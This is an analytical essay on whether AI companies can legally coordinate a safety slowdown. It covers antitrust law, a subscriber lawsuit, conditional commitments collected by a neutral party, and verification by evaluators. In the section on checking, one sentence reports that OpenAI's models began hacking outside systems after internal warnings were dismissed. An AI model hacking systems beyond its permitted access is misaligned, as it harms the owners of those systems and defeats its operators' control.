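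The simplest way to meet Kaplan's objection about gaming is to hold a model back if it crosses *any* of the four thresholds. A company would then have to game all four measures at once. But this rule would also produce more false alarms. If each measure wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, and the errors are independent, the four together will flag about 34 per cent. Companies would accept that only if a flag led to a short review rather than a long ban.

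OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that nothing in the charter would let anyone measure whether the condition has been met. OpenAI's *Our principles* is vaguer, stating only that the company expects periods when it will need to collaborate with others before proceeding.

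### What antitrust law endangers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since every contract restrains somebody, courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means that the companies lose without a chance to show that the agreement did any good. These include price fixing and agreements to limit output, and a joint pause in AI development looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

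Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that the danger depends on how companies design the pause. He works from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact to pause together risks being illegal per se. In an intermediate design, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. A plaintiff would also use the features that make a pause work, such as notification, checks and penalties for leaving, to prove that an agreement existed.

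Companies also cannot count on a safety defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause meant to prevent catastrophe, because most of the people at risk are not the companies' customers. That is a reasonable hope, but a company's lawyer cannot rely on it.

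The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after the executives' public posts of 12 September. Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed on a slowdown largely through those posts, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Executives praising the same essay on the same day is weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit shows that companies can be sued over very little contact.

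Antitrust damages could be large because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month, or $4.8 billion a year, and a jury finds that a pact made their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less. They would lose $240 million a year, and the award would be $720 million for each year of the pact. Plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies, so a company does not reduce its risk by joining a larger group.

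### What officials have said, and the legal routes

In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In September Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

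Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Several narrower routes exist, most of which Felstead describes.

| Route | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Companies describe a plan, and the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge it | It does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs |
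| New guidelines for competitors | Could say that courts should judge safety work by the rule of reason | The agencies withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and have only opened an inquiry into replacing them |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and single instead of triple damages | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences | Covers AI safety research doubtfully, and pauses not at all |
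| Joint lobbying | Competitors may ask the government for a law together | Produces nothing unless the government acts |
| A law that orders companies to stop at a set threshold | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress seems unlikely to pass one soon |

AI companies can probably share warnings and test methods now, with legal advice, but should ask for a business review letter before doing much more. They cannot safely agree among themselves to slow down.

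### Four conditional promises

Suppose the legal problem were solved and four companies were each willing to slow down if enough of the others did. A neutral party privately asks each one how many others must join before it will. Company A says 1, B says 2, and C and D both say 3.

None of the four companies would ever move in public, because each needs at least one other to go first. So all four wait, and each can honestly say that its rivals are unwilling. But if all four joined, each would have three others with it, which is enough to meet every company's condition. The neutral party can see this and announce all four commitments at once.

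Now suppose D says 4, because it will not slow down unless a Chinese company does too. The neutral party starts by assuming all four are in and removes any company whose condition fails.

| Still in | Others each would have | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | D, which needs 4 |
| A, B, C | 2 | C, which needs 3 |
| A, B | 1 | B, which needs 2 |
| A | 0 | A, which needs 1 |

One company raised its condition by one, and an arrangement that all four would have joined disappeared.

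The method always finds the largest group that can work. It never removes a company that belongs to a workable group, because the companies in that group always have at least each other. Public announcements instead start from nobody and add companies one at a time, and they can stall even if one company is willing to go first. If A needed no others, it would announce alone, but B would still be waiting for one more company.

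This is roughly what happened with outside evaluators. Anthropic acted alone, and the White House Accord then called for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic could afford to act alone because an evaluator costs a company little compared with delaying a model.

Each company's answer depends on how many others say yes, unlike in two-party mediation, where a mediator can put the same terms to both sides and reveal a yes only if both agree. The neutral party also learns which conditions are preventing agreement. It could ask D whether it would accept a promise to reconsider in six months instead of a Chinese member. If D refused, it could ask C whether two other companies would be enough. If C agreed, A, B and C could go ahead without D. The neutral party should not tell anyone else what D said.

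The prospect of these second conversations gives companies a reason to exaggerate their conditions. C might say 3 when it would accept 2, in the hope of bringing D in. If D's true condition is 4 and nobody goes back to ask, C's exaggeration prevents a three-company arrangement that C wanted. The best compromise may be to hold two rounds and announce them in advance.

### Cheating and checking

Asking companies in private how many others must slow down before they will does not prevent cheating. A company that intends to cheat will give a low number, such as one, and then secretly continue its own work while its rivals slow down.

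A larger group makes the problem worse, since every extra member might cheat. In the earlier trust calculation, a government did better by holding back only if it was more than two-thirds sure the other side would do the same. Suppose a company faces the same payoffs and a single cheat would spoil the arrangement. If it thinks each of three rivals is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do is 73 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold. At 85 per cent each, the chance falls to 61 per cent, and the company does better by not holding back. If checks were good enough to lower the threshold to one third, 70 per cent each would be enough.

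Checking a company is easier than checking a government because evaluators can work in the company's offices. Amodei compares this with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators need real access, since a company's own executives can ignore bad news. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

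The evaluators could tell the neutral party only whether each company was keeping its promise, without revealing how its models work. If D broke the promise, the neutral party would tell the others, and the arrangement would unravel in the same order as in the table. That threat should deter D, because breaking its promise would end its rivals' restraint too. But one false accusation could also end the arrangement, so the neutral party should give the accused company perhaps two weeks to answer before telling anyone else.

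### Collusion with a neutral party in the middle

Companies cannot avoid antitrust law by giving secret answers to a neutral party, and doing so might increase their legal risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy even without direct evidence that the distributors had talked to one another, because each knew that the plan involved the others and went along with it. If four companies each told a go-between how many rivals must join, a plaintiff would have stronger evidence than that letter.

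To use the method legally, the neutral party could instead ask how many others must publicly support a particular bill before a company will support it too. The law lets competitors lobby together, and even the plaintiffs in the California case say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. If the bill passed, each company would slow down because the law required it. The neutral party could also ask about incident reports or access for evaluators, neither of which would restrict any company's output. In either case, it should show its rules to the Justice Department before collecting any answers.

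AI companies that lobby together can be accused of regulatory capture, that is, of writing rules to suit themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks why it should have a say in the pace.

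Karpf's point holds whatever the executives' motives are. Critics cannot find out whether an executive is sincere, but they can see which companies a rule would burden most. A fixed ceiling burdens the leader most, because the leader reaches it first. A waiting period preserves the leader's position, and a long list of paperwork for every developer hurts small companies most. Leading companies that want to be believed should support a rule that lets their rivals catch up. It would also help to publish the terms, give them an expiry date, apply them only to the most capable models, and keep prices and customers out of the talks.

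### Companies outside the room

A rule that lets rivals catch up also helps companies outside the agreement. Anthropic warned that a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. Members could agree to lift the limit once an outsider came within, say, three months of them. But then any member that wanted to leave would have a reason to exaggerate how close outsiders were. The neutral measurements would therefore also have to cover outsiders' models, which is easy for released ones but impossible for unreleased ones.

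The most important companies outside these talks are Chinese. Neither Axios nor The Decoder names anyone from a Chinese company among the signers of "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's plan starts with companies in democratic countries and leaves China to governments. China's largest developers stayed away from the Shaikh Group's meetings in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum is not an inviting place to start talks with them, because its members have since been cooperating against Chinese copying.

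Chinese companies have nevertheless made safety promises. The Beijing developer Zhipu AI was one of 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that signed voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it would set itself. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. No neutral party checks compliance with either set, and neither depends on what rivals do, which keeps the legal risk low but probably also limits the effect.

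In the worked example, a fifth company, from China, would save the arrangement by promising to slow down if four others did, because every company's condition would then be met. But a Chinese company would almost certainly ask Beijing before making that promise, and an American company that shared technical details with it could break export controls. China's competition law bans agreements to limit output but allows exceptions in the public interest, so Beijing could permit a pause more readily than Washington has been willing to.

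Two separate groups might therefore work better than one. The Chinese industry alliance could collect answers from its members while a neutral party in the United States collected answers about a bill, and each group could count the other as a single member. D would get its Chinese participation without meeting a Chinese competitor. Both governments would have to allow the two announcements on the same day, and so far neither has shown any wish to.
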